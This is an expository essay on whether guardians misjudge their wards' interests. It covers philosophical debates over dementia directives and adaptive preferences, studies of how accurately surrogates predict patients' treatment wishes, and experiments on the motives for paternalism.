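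Dworkin (1986) also argued from autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. He denied that we respect people's choices mainly because people are the best judges of their own interests, since we also respect choices that they themselves think bad for them. For example, we let people smoke even though many smokers would prefer not to. He conceded that if people's judgment of their own interests were the only reason to respect their choices, Margo's directive would carry little weight, because people judge poorly about "circumstances they have never encountered". He thought the real point of autonomy was to let people shape their whole lives, including how they end, by their own values.

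Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. An accident leaves the man temporarily deranged, and he demands a transfusion, though he will be appalled by it when he recovers. Dworkin thinks that giving it to him would violate his autonomy, because he has lost the capacity to revoke his earlier decision. The later regret is not what matters, since Dworkin would give the transfusion to a sane Witness who pleaded for it, even if everyone knew he would regret it the next day. The argument therefore also applies to a patient with serious dementia, such as Margo, who has lost the same capacity but will never recover and reproach anyone. Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences", because it implies that autonomy requires refusing a demented patient's own pleas for treatment. He allows that there might be other good reasons to treat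 her.

Dresser thinks a guardian should attend to the patient as she is now. Treatment decisions can affect only the present and future, so Dresser sees no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. She accepts that dignity and privacy may be part of the well-being of an average competent person. But in a passage that *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes, she calls it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

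In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejects a different part of Dworkin's argument, the claim that people with dementia can no longer have critical interests. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to arrange a visit from her grandchildren but still think that family ties matter. Jaworska would have the guardian arrange the visit for her. Francis describes a real example, a man with moderate to severe dementia who could no longer do science but felt a sense of accomplishment from helping a researcher study Alzheimer's.

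Jaworska holds that a patient who still values things has the authority to set aside what she valued before. In the encyclopedia entry, Jaworska also argues that a demented patient's interest in survival can outweigh her earlier interest in how her life story ends, even if she can no longer value anything. The reason is that a period of senility does limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well, while the patient would lose everything she has left by dying.

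### A mistake about facts or a choice between interests?

Margo's guardian could be mistaken about whether she is as contented as she looks, whether she still values anything, or whether she knew when she signed that people with dementia can be happy. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, warns that contented dementia is not usual and that many patients are often frightened or anxious. A guardian who expects a patient to be like Margo could therefore fail to notice that the patient is suffering.

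To set such mistakes aside, Hawkins imagines Rupina, who understood when she signed her directive that she might be happy with dementia. She refused treatment anyway because she disliked the thought of ending her life that way. She is now happy most of the time and has told her carers she is afraid of dying. Two guardians might agree about all of this and still disagree about whether to give her antibiotics, and they could not find out who was right by observing her further.

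If there is a correct answer about what is good for Rupina, one of these guardians has misread her interests in the strict sense. He knows everything relevant about her past and present, so his mistake is philosophical. If she really has two conflicting sets of interests, neither guardian has necessarily misread them, because each would be giving up one thing that is good for her to secure another.

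Hawkins argues that Rupina's past desires have no bearing on what is good for her now, so she should have the antibiotics if her own good is all that matters. She gives the example of Fariya, who longed for years to publish her poetry and then decided to become a literary critic. Fariya is now glad the poems were never published, because people in her field don't take published poets seriously as critics. A friend who arranged to publish them now would harm her. Her old desire is irrelevant, so the friend would not need to weigh it against her current one.

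Dworkin could reply that Fariya changed her mind while competent, whereas Rupina lost the ability to hold her former view. That is a good reason to think Rupina never revoked her decision, but it doesn't show that dying would benefit her when she enjoys her life and fears death. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, which defends Dworkin, points out that parents willingly lose sleep to raise their children and that athletes endure pain to win. But these people still care about what their discomfort is for, and Rupina no longer does. Hawkins therefore seems right about well-being. Dworkin's argument from autonomy is stronger, because a guardian may owe it to Rupina to honour her decision even if doing so is bad for her. Hawkins deliberately leaves that possibility open.

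Francis proposes a compromise between them. The more clearly a patient expressed her earlier choice, the more weight it should have, but strong evidence about her present experience should prevail over vague indications of what she once wanted. A signed directive that describes Margo's situation exactly would count for much more than a daughter's memory that her mother hated hospitals.

### When people want too little

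A person's current wants can also mislead a guardian. A care home resident might beg for months to go outside and then stop asking. She may have come to like the lounge, or she may have given up. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by getting used to limited options, and many think such preferences are poor evidence of what is good for that person.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term, and his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was interested in changes in preference that happen without a person's awareness or control, which he distinguished from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. The fox's preference changed because he could not reach the grapes, so it is a poor reason to think he is no worse off without them.

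The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to women in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, which she seems to have seen as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavy work at a brick kiln for less than the men earned and did not protest, because she thought that was how things were. If well-being meant getting what you actually want, someone could improve these women's lives by persuading them to want even less. Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she judges lives partly by a list of central human capabilities, things people should be able to do and be.

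Nussbaum answers the worry that her list makes her the kind of guardian Mill feared by arguing that governments should give people capabilities without requiring them to use them. For example, a woman should be able to leave a violent husband, but officials should not force her to. Vasanti eventually left her husband and came to believe firmly that he had wronged her. Her change of mind supports Nussbaum's suspicion that Vasanti's earlier acceptance was a poor guide to what was good for her, although one story cannot show how often acceptance is misleading.

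The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that accounts like Nussbaum's too easily portray women as mere victims of backward cultures. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader wants outsiders to treat oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among the options they have. A woman who eats last so that her husband won't beat her may know that she needs more food. An outsider who lectures her on nutrition has misunderstood her situation. Khader thinks such choices are a problem because they don't lead to a flourishing life, and she doesn't assume that the people who make them lack autonomy.

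Elizabeth Barnes raises a related objection about disabled people, many of whom rate their own lives more highly than outsiders do. Liberal Currents' *Disability and Hermeneutical Injustice* explains that Barnes considers disability neutral for well-being and thinks firsthand testimony deserves much more attention. An outsider who dismisses a blind woman's satisfaction as adaptation has usually assumed that blindness is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. He would treat any misery she reported as evidence for his view and any happiness as adaptation, so nothing she said could change his mind. He could dismiss the contentment of almost any minority in the same way.

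Barnes's objection is strong against treating adaptation as a reason to ignore someone, but it does not show that people never adapt to real deprivation. *Disability, rationality, and justice* warns against both mistakes, and distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. The care home resident may truly be happy in the lounge and still be entitled to an unlocked door. Her guardian can also learn more about what she wants by unlocking it for a few weeks and offering to walk with her. If she goes out every day, she had probably given up on going out, and if she tries it twice and returns to her chair, she may prefer the lounge.

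### Working out a person's good together

Margo and Vasanti had values that a guardian could ask about or try to reconstruct. Some wards have never been able to make major decisions, and courts have sometimes treated them as if they had no wishes worth knowing. McCarthy and Howard's *Supported Decision-Making* criticises a 2007 ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington about surgery on people with intellectual disabilities. The court reasoned that these patients' true wishes were unknowable because they had never had the legal capacity to decide, although the plaintiffs had stated clear wishes about the surgery.

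Jaworska offers a better way of applying the best interests standard to such patients, which is to reconstruct their point of view from what they value. A child or a disabled adult may be unable to understand the consequences of two treatments but care a great deal about dancing, which one of the treatments would make impossible. A guardian who considers only survival and pain would miss this. Jaworska does not think that each thing a patient values should settle the matter, because he may not realise that pursuing it would destroy other things he values. Infants and people with the most severe brain damage may have no point of view to reconstruct, so their guardians have to rely more on general goods such as comfort.

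Francis and the philosopher Anita Silvers argue that people with cognitive disabilities can have their own conception of the good even if they need help to form it. They point out that all of us work out what we value partly through other people. They compare the helper to an artificial leg, which does some of the work of a natural leg but doesn't decide where to go. The helper does some of the reasoning and communicating, suggests alternatives when an idea won't work, and keeps his own personality and ideals out of the resulting conception.

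It may be hard for a guardian to help someone express his own view of a good life without substituting her own. McCarthy and Howard quote Kristina Chew, the mother of Charlie, an autistic boy who speaks very little. Chew acknowledges that she "may be very wrong about what he experiences" and that he may never be able to correct her. She also worries about replacing his voice with her own. Even a mother who tries only to support her son's thinking has to decide what his gestures mean, and she may not notice how much of the interpretation is hers.

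McCarthy and Howard also doubt that all patients would want such a self-effacing helper, since patients may trust a helper for her judgment and affection. They would let helpers contribute ideas but require them to justify each decision openly in terms of what the patient cares about. The patient must have chances to object to the decision and to the helper, and can reject a helper without giving a reason. Doctors and social workers should question interpretations that don't fit what they have seen, which is important for someone like Charlie because a helper who misunderstands his wishes may also misunderstand his objections.

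The philosopher Eva Kittay has written for many years about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and does not speak. Kittay says that Sesha loves music and delights in the people close to her, and that raising her overturned a philosopher's assumption that the capacity to reason makes a human life worthwhile. One chapter of Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) takes its title from words that Sesha's carer said to her: "Not my way, Sesha. Your way. Slowly." Kittay has watched her daughter's reactions for decades, while most of the philosophers who have ranked people like Sesha alongside animals have never met her. This gives Kittay's account some weight, though a sceptic could reply that a loving mother sees more than is there.

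### Choices that change the person

A guardian must sometimes make choices that help determine what the ward values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that a person cannot adequately imagine beforehand and that change what she cares about, such as having a child or, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Someone who tries to decide by picturing her future life doesn't know what it will be like, and she is judging it by preferences she may no longer have when it arrives.

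Hearing parents face such a choice when they decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, which gives some access to sound. The decision may affect whether the child grows up mainly among people who speak or people who sign. Whichever they choose, the child may grow up to be glad of it, because her upbringing helped form the values by which she judges their choice. Patients who later approve of forced treatment may likewise be judging it by values that the treatment helped form.

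The parents cannot consult the baby's settled values, since she has none. A hedonist would say that they can still be wrong about which life would contain more enjoyment, and an objective list theorist would say the same about friendship or achievement. A desire theorist would find it harder to say that they are wrong, because each life would produce different desires and might satisfy them equally well. If so, there is no single correct answer for the parents to get wrong.

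Margo had the same difficulty when she signed her directive, because she had never lived with dementia. Her guardian hasn't either, but he can see how she reacts to it.

### What holds on every account

The weak claim, that a benevolent guardian can harm a ward by misreading her interests, is true on all three accounts of well-being. A guardian's sincere belief that something is good for a ward doesn't make it pleasant, satisfy her desires or give her friends. Wards can also be wrong about their own interests. Hawkins observes that philosophers rarely claim that a person's judgments about her own good determine what that good is, because the idea is so implausible.

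The strong claim, that guardians should usually hold back, depends more on what makes a life go well. Theories that count what people actually want support it most, and those that count what people would want if fully informed support it less. Hedonism supports deferring to a ward about whether she is miserable today, but not necessarily about whether she will be next year. Objective list theories support the claim least, unless they rank freedom to run one's own life highly.

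On any plausible account of what makes a life go well, a guardian who makes no effort to learn what his ward feels and cares about risks harming her. Jaworska argues that any reasonable theory must count achieving what a person values as a large part of her good. A strict hedonist would disagree, but he would still want to know what she values because it helps predict what she will enjoy. Many ordinary decisions don't require a guardian to choose between the theories. The resident who has walked outdoors every day of her life enjoys her walk and wants it, and it gives her exercise and company, which would be on most lists of what is good for people. A patient with a broken hip needs painkillers whichever theory is correct.

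## How accurately do families and guardians predict what a person wants?

A guardian who wants to honour a ward's wishes often has to guess them. Researchers have tested such guesses for decades, mostly for medical decisions near the end of life. They ask a patient who can still speak for herself what she would want in an imagined illness, for example whether she would want a ventilator if she were in a coma with little chance of waking. They then ask her surrogate, the person who would decide for her, to predict her answer, and compare the two answers.

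Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled sixteen studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, with almost 20,000 answers to compare. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment with the patient. This is still the standard estimate. A review of intensive care for patients over eighty by Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026), *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, repeats that surrogates are wrong in a third of cases.

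These studies test substituted judgment, which means predicting what the patient would choose. A surrogate can get this wrong without being wrong about the patient's interests. Suppose a father would refuse dialysis because he wrongly believes it is agonising, and his daughter predicts that he would accept it. Her prediction is wrong, but she may be right about what is good for him. Still, a surrogate who is wrong about what a patient wants has often missed something that matters to the patient. On desire theories, which hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, the two kinds of error are nearly the same.

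### Why 68% can mean very little

Tossing a coin would correctly predict a patient's answer to a yes-or-no question about 50% of the time, but that is too low a baseline for judging families when most patients want the same thing. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would accept it. A stranger who has met none of them and guesses "refuse" every time is right for 80 patients. If the patients' families predict correctly for three quarters of each group, they are right for only 75.

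| | Right about the 80 who would refuse | Right about the 20 who would accept | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who always says "refuse" | 80 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Families | 60 | 15 | 75% | 59% | 0.39 |

The stranger gets the higher raw score without knowing anything about any particular patient. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa. They first work out how often the predictions would match the answers if someone shuffled the predictions and dealt them out at random. The families predict "refuse" 65 times and "accept" 35 times, so the expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35, or 59%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

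kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For the families this is 0.16 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.39. A perfect predictor would score 1, and the stranger scores 0.

Kappa measures how well surrogates can tell patients who want treatment from those who don't, not how many patients get what they want. The stranger gives more patients what they want, but he would deny treatment to all 20 who want it. The families would deny it to only five of those patients, but they would also treat 20 others who would have refused. The families' errors are probably less serious if the treatment is a few days on a ventilator that might save a life, while the stranger's may be less serious if it is months of invasive care with no prospect of recovery.

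Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or older about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses, and had each patient's chosen surrogate predict the answers. Predictions based on the patients' most common preferences were as accurate overall as the surrogates' predictions. The surrogates may still have known things about individual patients that this method misses, since two methods can be equally accurate but right about different people. Researchers have since proposed computer programs that would refine the method.

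Preferences were even more one-sided in *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same questionnaire. If doctors thought they were unlikely ever to regain the capacity to decide, 94.6% would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures. Someone who gave that answer for everybody would be right about 95% of the time. The partners' best result on any question was 81%, so they did worse than that on this one. Part of the gap may come from caution, because partners could answer "don't know".

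### What partners think they know

Meier and colleagues also asked people how well they knew their partner's wishes, and more than 80% said "rather well" or "very well". Participants then rated, on a four-point scale, how much their partner cared about eleven aspects of dying, such as being free of pain, not being a burden and choosing the place of death. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the eleven. They also predicted their partner's wishes about three specific medical treatments, and got an average of 1.9 right.

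Their results look much better if "very important" and "important" count as the same answer, and the two lower options do too. By this measure they were right on 8.6 of eleven. A wife who thinks not being a burden is important to her husband, when he would say very important, hasn't misunderstood him badly. But people can also score well on this looser measure by knowing what nearly everyone wants. More than nine in ten respondents said it was important or very important to be able to feed themselves and to communicate, so a partner could get those right without knowing anything personal.

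The people who felt surest tended to be more accurate, so confidence is some evidence of accuracy, but it is a poor reason to stop asking. Someone who believes she already knows her husband's wishes has little reason to bring up an awkward subject, and Meier and colleagues suspect this is why many couples never discuss it.

### Predicting for people with dementia

For people with dementia, average accuracy is about the same, but results vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) covers 34 articles on how well carers and people with dementia understand each other about end-of-life care, or on how to improve that understanding. Median accuracy was 71%, with about half the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%. Some of the studies involved patients without dementia who were asked to imagine having it, so not all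 the carers were already looking after someone with the disease.

In a small 2009 experiment, researchers showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave others only a verbal description. All eight surrogates who saw the video correctly predicted which of three kinds of care the person they represented would choose, compared with two of the six who did not see it. Fourteen pairs are far too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that some surrogates predict wrongly because they can't picture the illness, even if they know the patient well.

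Accuracy also depends as much on the question as on the person answering it. In a study of 235 pairs, surrogates were 71% accurate about treatment in severe dementia but only 36% accurate about treatment after a stroke. They were more likely to be wrong when they and the patient disagreed about how good life would be in the imagined condition. In another study, of 60 pairs, average accuracy was only 39%, and it was 51% even for the patient's current state of health. It therefore makes little sense to give a particular daughter a single accuracy score, since she may predict one decision very well and the next very badly.

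Very few of these studies cover the decisions that a ward faces most often, but one is about where to live. Surrogates predicted whether an older person would want residential care with 79.5% accuracy if that person's mind was intact and 62.5% if it was impaired. They were therefore less accurate for the people they were most likely to have to decide for. T's friend M did not have to predict what T wanted, because T kept telling everyone that she wanted to go home. The strongest practical lesson of the accuracy studies may be that guardians should not guess what a ward wants when the ward can still tell them.

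The reviews seem to disagree about whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and his co-authors found no benefit, while Clayton and colleagues list five articles in which some form of planning was associated with better predictions. The kind of conversation may explain some of this disagreement. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with the surrogate in detail. In a survey of 2,750 couples, discussions made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, but no less likely to be wrong. A remark like "I don't want to be a vegetable" could have this effect, since it leaves a son feeling informed without telling him whether his mother would accept a feeding tube for a month. Detailed conversations also may not cause much of the improvement, because families who have them may understand each other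 better to begin with.

Carers tend to underestimate how much things matter to people with dementia. In a study of 267 pairs, carers generally knew which things were important to the person but rated 16 of 24 as less important than the person did. Later studies found the same pattern, including a 2019 study of 228 pairs. Three quarters of the carers in that study broadly shared the person's understanding of what mattered, and the rest underestimated how much things mattered, especially who gives the care, not being a burden, and taking part in social activities. A consistent error like this is more worrying than a random one because consulting a second carer won't cancel it out. It is also easier to correct, since a carer who knows about it can assume that company at lunch probably matters more to her mother than it seems to.

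### Parents and children

Parents know their children far better than most guardians know their wards, and many children can report on their own lives by about the age of eight. Researchers have therefore given parents and children matching questionnaires on the child's quality of life. These questionnaires come closer than the treatment studies to testing whether parents understand their child's interests, because they cover how the child's life is going as well as what she wants.

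Eiser and Morse (2001), in *Can Parents Rate Their Child's Health-Related Quality of Life?*, reviewed the early studies and found that parents agreed with their children fairly well about physical matters, such as symptoms and whether the child could run, but less well about feelings and friendships. Mill would have predicted this difference, since loneliness is often harder to see than a limp.

Whether parents overestimate or underestimate their child's quality of life depends on the child's health. A later review, *Parent–Child Agreement Across Child Health-Related Quality of Life Instruments* (Upton, Lawford and Eiser, 2008), found that parents of healthy children tend to rate their children's lives more highly than the children do, while parents of children with health conditions tend to rate them lower. *Determinants of Child-Parent Agreement in Quality-of-Life Reports* (White-Koning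 and colleagues, 2007), a study of 500 European children with cerebral palsy aged eight to twelve, found that the children gave higher ratings than their parents in eight of ten areas of life. Parents who found parenting stressful gave especially low ratings. But when a child reported severe pain, the parent was more likely to give the higher rating.

These parents could therefore overestimate some of a child's problems and underestimate others. A mother might think her son's disability spoils his life more than he thinks it does, and put him through an operation he doesn't need. She might also fail to notice how much his leg hurts, and leave him without painkillers.

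Children's answers can be inaccurate. A ten-year-old may give a cheerful answer to please an interviewer, or forget last week's misery, which a parent may remember better. So when parent and child differ, researchers usually call it disagreement rather than parental error. But the child has better evidence about their own present pain or loneliness, and a guardian would need a strong reason to prefer the parent's rating.

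### How well patients predict themselves

Surrogates' predictions look less inaccurate when compared with how well patients' own earlier answers match their current wishes. If a patient's answers change from one year to the next, even a surrogate who remembered everything she had said would sometimes be wrong about what she wants now.

Studies differ on how stable people's treatment preferences are. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, Spain, said whether they would want treatment in six kinds of illness, and answered again eighteen months later. The preferences of 86% did not change. Sicker people seem to change their minds more. Sviri and colleagues describe a study of outpatients with advanced lung disease, heart failure or kidney failure, in which more than a third changed their preference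 about resuscitation or mechanical ventilation at least once within a year. People are also unsure which conditions would be worse than dying. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study of 50 elderly people, some of whom rated a condition as worse than death and, months later, as better than death.

So a fair target for surrogates is well below 100%. The Spanish study counts patients and the accuracy studies count answers, so subtracting 68 from 86 doesn't give the surrogates' real error. Patients and surrogates in accuracy studies usually answer at about the same time, so changes of mind over months can't explain why they disagree. Some of the disagreement may arise because patients have no settled view about being in a coma and would answer differently if asked again later that day.

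Changing preferences matter more for the choice between a surrogate and a document. A directive a man signed five years ago is also a prediction of what he would want today, but it can't account for his divorce or the year he has since spent in a wheelchair. Sviri and colleagues mention changes in health, mobility, mood and marital status as reasons to ask patients again. A daughter who has seen him adjust to the wheelchair may predict his wishes better than the directive does, though her closeness to him might also lead her to mistake her own hopes for his wishes.

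Surrogates may still predict patients' preferences more accurately than physicians do, according to Meier and colleagues. In one study that Sviri and colleagues cite, patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Those patients had said what they wanted, so much of the mismatch presumably came from failures to ask, listen or write down the answers.

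### Knowing a wish and following it

A correct prediction protects a patient only if the surrogate acts on it. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) separated prediction from action in a nationally representative US survey experiment, in which respondents read about an older hospital patient and recommended a treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had dementia and what planning she had done for her care. Respondents were more likely to ignore a wish for life-extending treatment and recommend comfort care if she had dementia, and more likely to ignore a wish for comfort care and recommend life-extending treatment if she did not.

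These respondents knew what the patient wanted, because the description told them. They seem to have applied their own view of which lives were worth prolonging. In doing so they may have misread her interests, an error that can't be detected by measuring how accurately people predict a patient's wishes. But the respondents were members of the public giving advice about an invented stranger, and real families may feel more bound by a promise.

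Some surrogates reject the task of predicting what the patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Five said they would have no use for a program that predicted the patient's preferences, because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Many of the others liked the idea but thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. *How Surrogates Decide* (2017) divided surrogates for older patients at three hospitals into those who put the patient's preferences first and those who put the patient's well-being first.

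*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) criticises this line of research on similar grounds. It compares the standard study to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television show in which couples guessed each other's answers, and argues that scholars preoccupied with whether surrogates "get it right" have failed to see how they actually decide. The criticism is fair, because a son in a real intensive care unit can question doctors, argue with his sister, see his father flinch when a nurse moves the tube, and change a decision that is going badly. But he is also frightened and short of sleep. Nobody knows whether real surrogates do better or worse than 68%, because a patient who needs one can't say whether the surrogate chose correctly.

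### Patients who want their family to decide anyway

Many patients would accept a surrogate's mistakes. In *Patients Who Want Their Family and Physician to Make Resuscitation Decisions for Them*, Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked more than 1,100 seriously ill or very old hospital patients whether, if they lost the ability to decide, doctors should follow their stated preferences or let their family and physician decide. Between 71% and 78%, depending on the group, chose their family and physician.

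Inaccurate predictions are a weaker reason for guardians to hold back when the person cares more about who decides than about which treatment is chosen. Suppose a woman would refuse a ventilator, but she cares more that her husband makes the decision and can live with it. If he chooses the ventilator, he has mispredicted her view of ventilators but still respected what she wanted most. An accuracy study would count this as a failure. The republican objection to unchecked power is also weaker here, because she gave him the power herself.

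Her permission doesn't prevent harm, though, because she may still spend her last month attached to a machine she would have hated. She may also have trusted her husband because she assumed he knew her wishes, and she might change her mind if she learned that he probably doesn't. Surveys suggest that this concern is real, since most patients, when made to choose, would rather have a method that predicts their wishes accurately than one that spares their family stress. In research that Sviri and colleagues cite, at least a third of surrogates suffered guilt, doubt or other distress over their decisions, often for months and sometimes for years.

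Patients also differ greatly in how strictly they want their instructions followed. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, asked 150 patients how much freedom their doctor and surrogate should have to override their instructions if doing so seemed best for the patient. Of these patients, 39% would allow none and 31% would allow complete freedom. Asking each patient while she can still answer could settle this, and the question is much easier than what she would want in a coma.

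### Guardians who are strangers

A patient's trust in her family does not extend to a guardian she has never met. In November 2026, Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues published a study of older patients for whom the University of Michigan's hospital had asked a court to appoint a guardian. In Michigan, even a spouse has no automatic right to make a patient's medical decisions unless the patient has signed a form naming them. Kornicki (2026) reports in *THE HOSPITAL PIPELINE* that 211 of the patients lived long enough to get a guardian. Just over half got someone they knew, and the rest got a professional.

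Marian Kornicki, who campaigns against abuses of guardianship, reads the study as evidence against guardians who are strangers to the patient. Her best evidence concerns palliative care, which aims to relieve the pain and discomfort of serious illness. She writes in *WHO GETS COMFORT* (2026) that patients who knew their guardians were much more likely to receive it, whatever insurance they had. She infers that a guardian who knows the patient "knows what comfort looks like for them" and asks for it.

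She may be right, but the study is observational, and courts did not assign guardians at random. People on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes, were much more likely to get a professional. Michigan Medicine's *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* describes patients with professional guardians as especially vulnerable. Many may have had no friend or relative who could take on the role, and someone that isolated could miss out on palliative care for other reasons, such as having no visitor to tell a nurse that she is in pain. The problem may also be neglect rather than misunderstanding, since a professional with dozens of wards may know that a patient would want relief but not get round to arranging it.

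The figures on going home give less support to the idea that a guardian's familiarity with the patient matters most. Nearly all of the patients had come to the hospital from their own homes, but Kornicki reports that only 20% returned there, and that 80% of those with professional guardians went elsewhere. If both figures are right, patients whose guardians knew them went home about as rarely as the others. Some were probably too ill to live at home, whoever their guardian was. A daughter may also know how much her mother wants to go home but be unable to find anyone to look after her there at night.

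## Why do well-meaning people misjudge what is good for others?

Relatives predict a patient's wishes wrongly about a third of the time, even though most of them love the patient. Psychologists and economists have looked for the causes of such errors, mostly by having students and members of the public make decisions for strangers. In an experiment, researchers can remove self-interest from a decision, which is nearly impossible in a real family, and see which mistakes remain. These experiments can't show how often real relatives or nurses make those mistakes.

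### Pushing others towards one's own ideals

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 participants in Cologne control over what strangers could choose. Each participant saw menus of three payment options for someone who would take part later. On one menu, the stranger could have €15 in six months, or €3 today and €10 in six months, or €5 today and €1 in six months, so taking money early reduced the total. The participant could remove one or two options, and her decision did not affect her own pay. She could also leave all three in place and send advice, in her own words or by putting a red asterisk beside an option she thought unwise.

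About 62% of participants removed an option at least once, although they could have relied on advice. They removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient one only 5%. Most of them meant well. In nearly two thirds of the cases where they restricted a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the stranger. When participants could raise another stranger's pay by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86% did so, and these participants removed the least patient option as often as the whole group did.

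People can reason from themselves to others in two ways. A man who can't leave a biscuit tin alone might hide it from his guests because he expects them to have the same weakness. Ambuehl and colleagues call this mistakes-projective paternalism. A man who never eats biscuits might hide the tin because he thinks nobody should want them. They call this ideals-projective paternalism, because he pushes his guests towards the standard he sets for himself.

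If people mostly project their own mistakes, impatient participants should be the strictest with strangers, because they know the temptation, but if people mostly project their ideals, patient participants should be. The researchers had measured each participant's own patience online several days earlier, using choices that looked quite different so that participants wouldn't match their answers just to seem consistent. The results fitted the second prediction. Among participants who ever removed an option, the most patient fifth allowed strangers about €1 less in early money than the least patient fifth did, out of a largest possible difference of €5.

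Participants' opinions about real laws followed the same pattern. The researchers asked the participants, who lived in Germany, about Swiss taxes they would not have to pay. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to support a higher tobacco tax, and frequent binge drinkers were less likely to support a higher alcohol tax. If people mainly wanted to save others from weaknesses they had themselves, the smokers and drinkers should have been the most supportive.

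Participants might instead have wanted to protect strangers from the temptation of immediate cash. To test this, the researchers removed immediate cash from some menus by delaying every payment by a week. Participants restricted these menus at least as often as the others, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

People who disapprove of impatience are not necessarily misjudging what is good for others. Patience paid much better on these menus, and Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions left strangers better off. But participants wrongly expected strangers to choose much as they would themselves, an error psychologists call the false consensus effect. The least patient participants predicted that a stranger with a free choice would take about €1.30 more in early money than the most patient participants predicted.

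A patient participant who removed the early payment could therefore believe she was stopping hardly anyone. Among those who intervened, 29.5% of the most patient quarter stopped more people than they realised, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Overestimates were more common in the group as a whole, perhaps because people tend to guess that others' choices are more evenly spread than they are. A care home manager who likes quiet evenings might likewise close the lounge at nine, believing that only one or two residents will mind.

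Participants adjusted their choices to what they knew about the stranger, but they started from their own preferences. In some rounds they learned whether he considered himself impatient and whether he regretted it. They were stricter with an impatient person who often regretted his decisions than with one who was happy as he was. Neither this information nor figures showing what most people had chosen weakened the link between participants' own patience and the patience they imposed.

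### What people impose on the uninformed

Mill would have stopped a man from crossing a damaged bridge only if the man did not know about the damage. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested whether ordinary people follow this principle. A stranger faced a choice between €15 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of nothing. Participants, who knew these odds and had no money at stake, could let the stranger choose or impose one of the two options on him.

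In a first experiment with 300 participants, the stranger could watch between zero and 1,000 trial draws of the gamble before choosing. Participants intervened less often when he could watch more draws. In a second experiment with 600 participants, 22% intervened when the stranger knew nothing about the odds, and about 8% did when he knew them exactly. So most participants left him alone even when he didn't know the odds, and his ignorance was a large part of why the others intervened.

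If a guardian does step in, Mill's reasoning implies that she should impose what the ward would choose if he knew the facts. Grossmann's model lets her give some weight to her own taste as well:

value of an option = φ × (guardian's liking for it) + (1 − φ) × (ward's liking for it)

Each liking is 1 for the option that person prefers and 0 for the other. A guardian who follows Mill has a φ of 0, and one who consults only her own taste has a φ of 1. Grossmann's estimate of φ was 0.29 when participants had to guess the stranger's taste and 0.43 when they knew for certain which option he would choose if fully informed. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that knowledge makes people more self-centred. The second estimate is also shaky, because a simpler analysis of the same decisions found no clear effect of the participant's taste. But the stranger's known preference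 certainly did not fully determine participants' choices.

Participants who intervened also favoured the safe option. When the participant and the stranger both preferred the certain €15, the participant imposed it in 43 of 54 cases. When both preferred the gamble, the participant imposed it in only 12 of 23 cases. In the other 11, the participant gave the stranger something neither of them would have chosen. Grossmann suggests this caution may come from fear of regret or guilt, since whoever imposes a gamble is responsible if it pays nothing.

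If that is right, some overprotective guardians do understand the interests of the people they protect. A nurse might love walking, know that her patient loves it too, and still keep him indoors because she would feel guilty if he fell. She gives too much weight to her own peace of mind.

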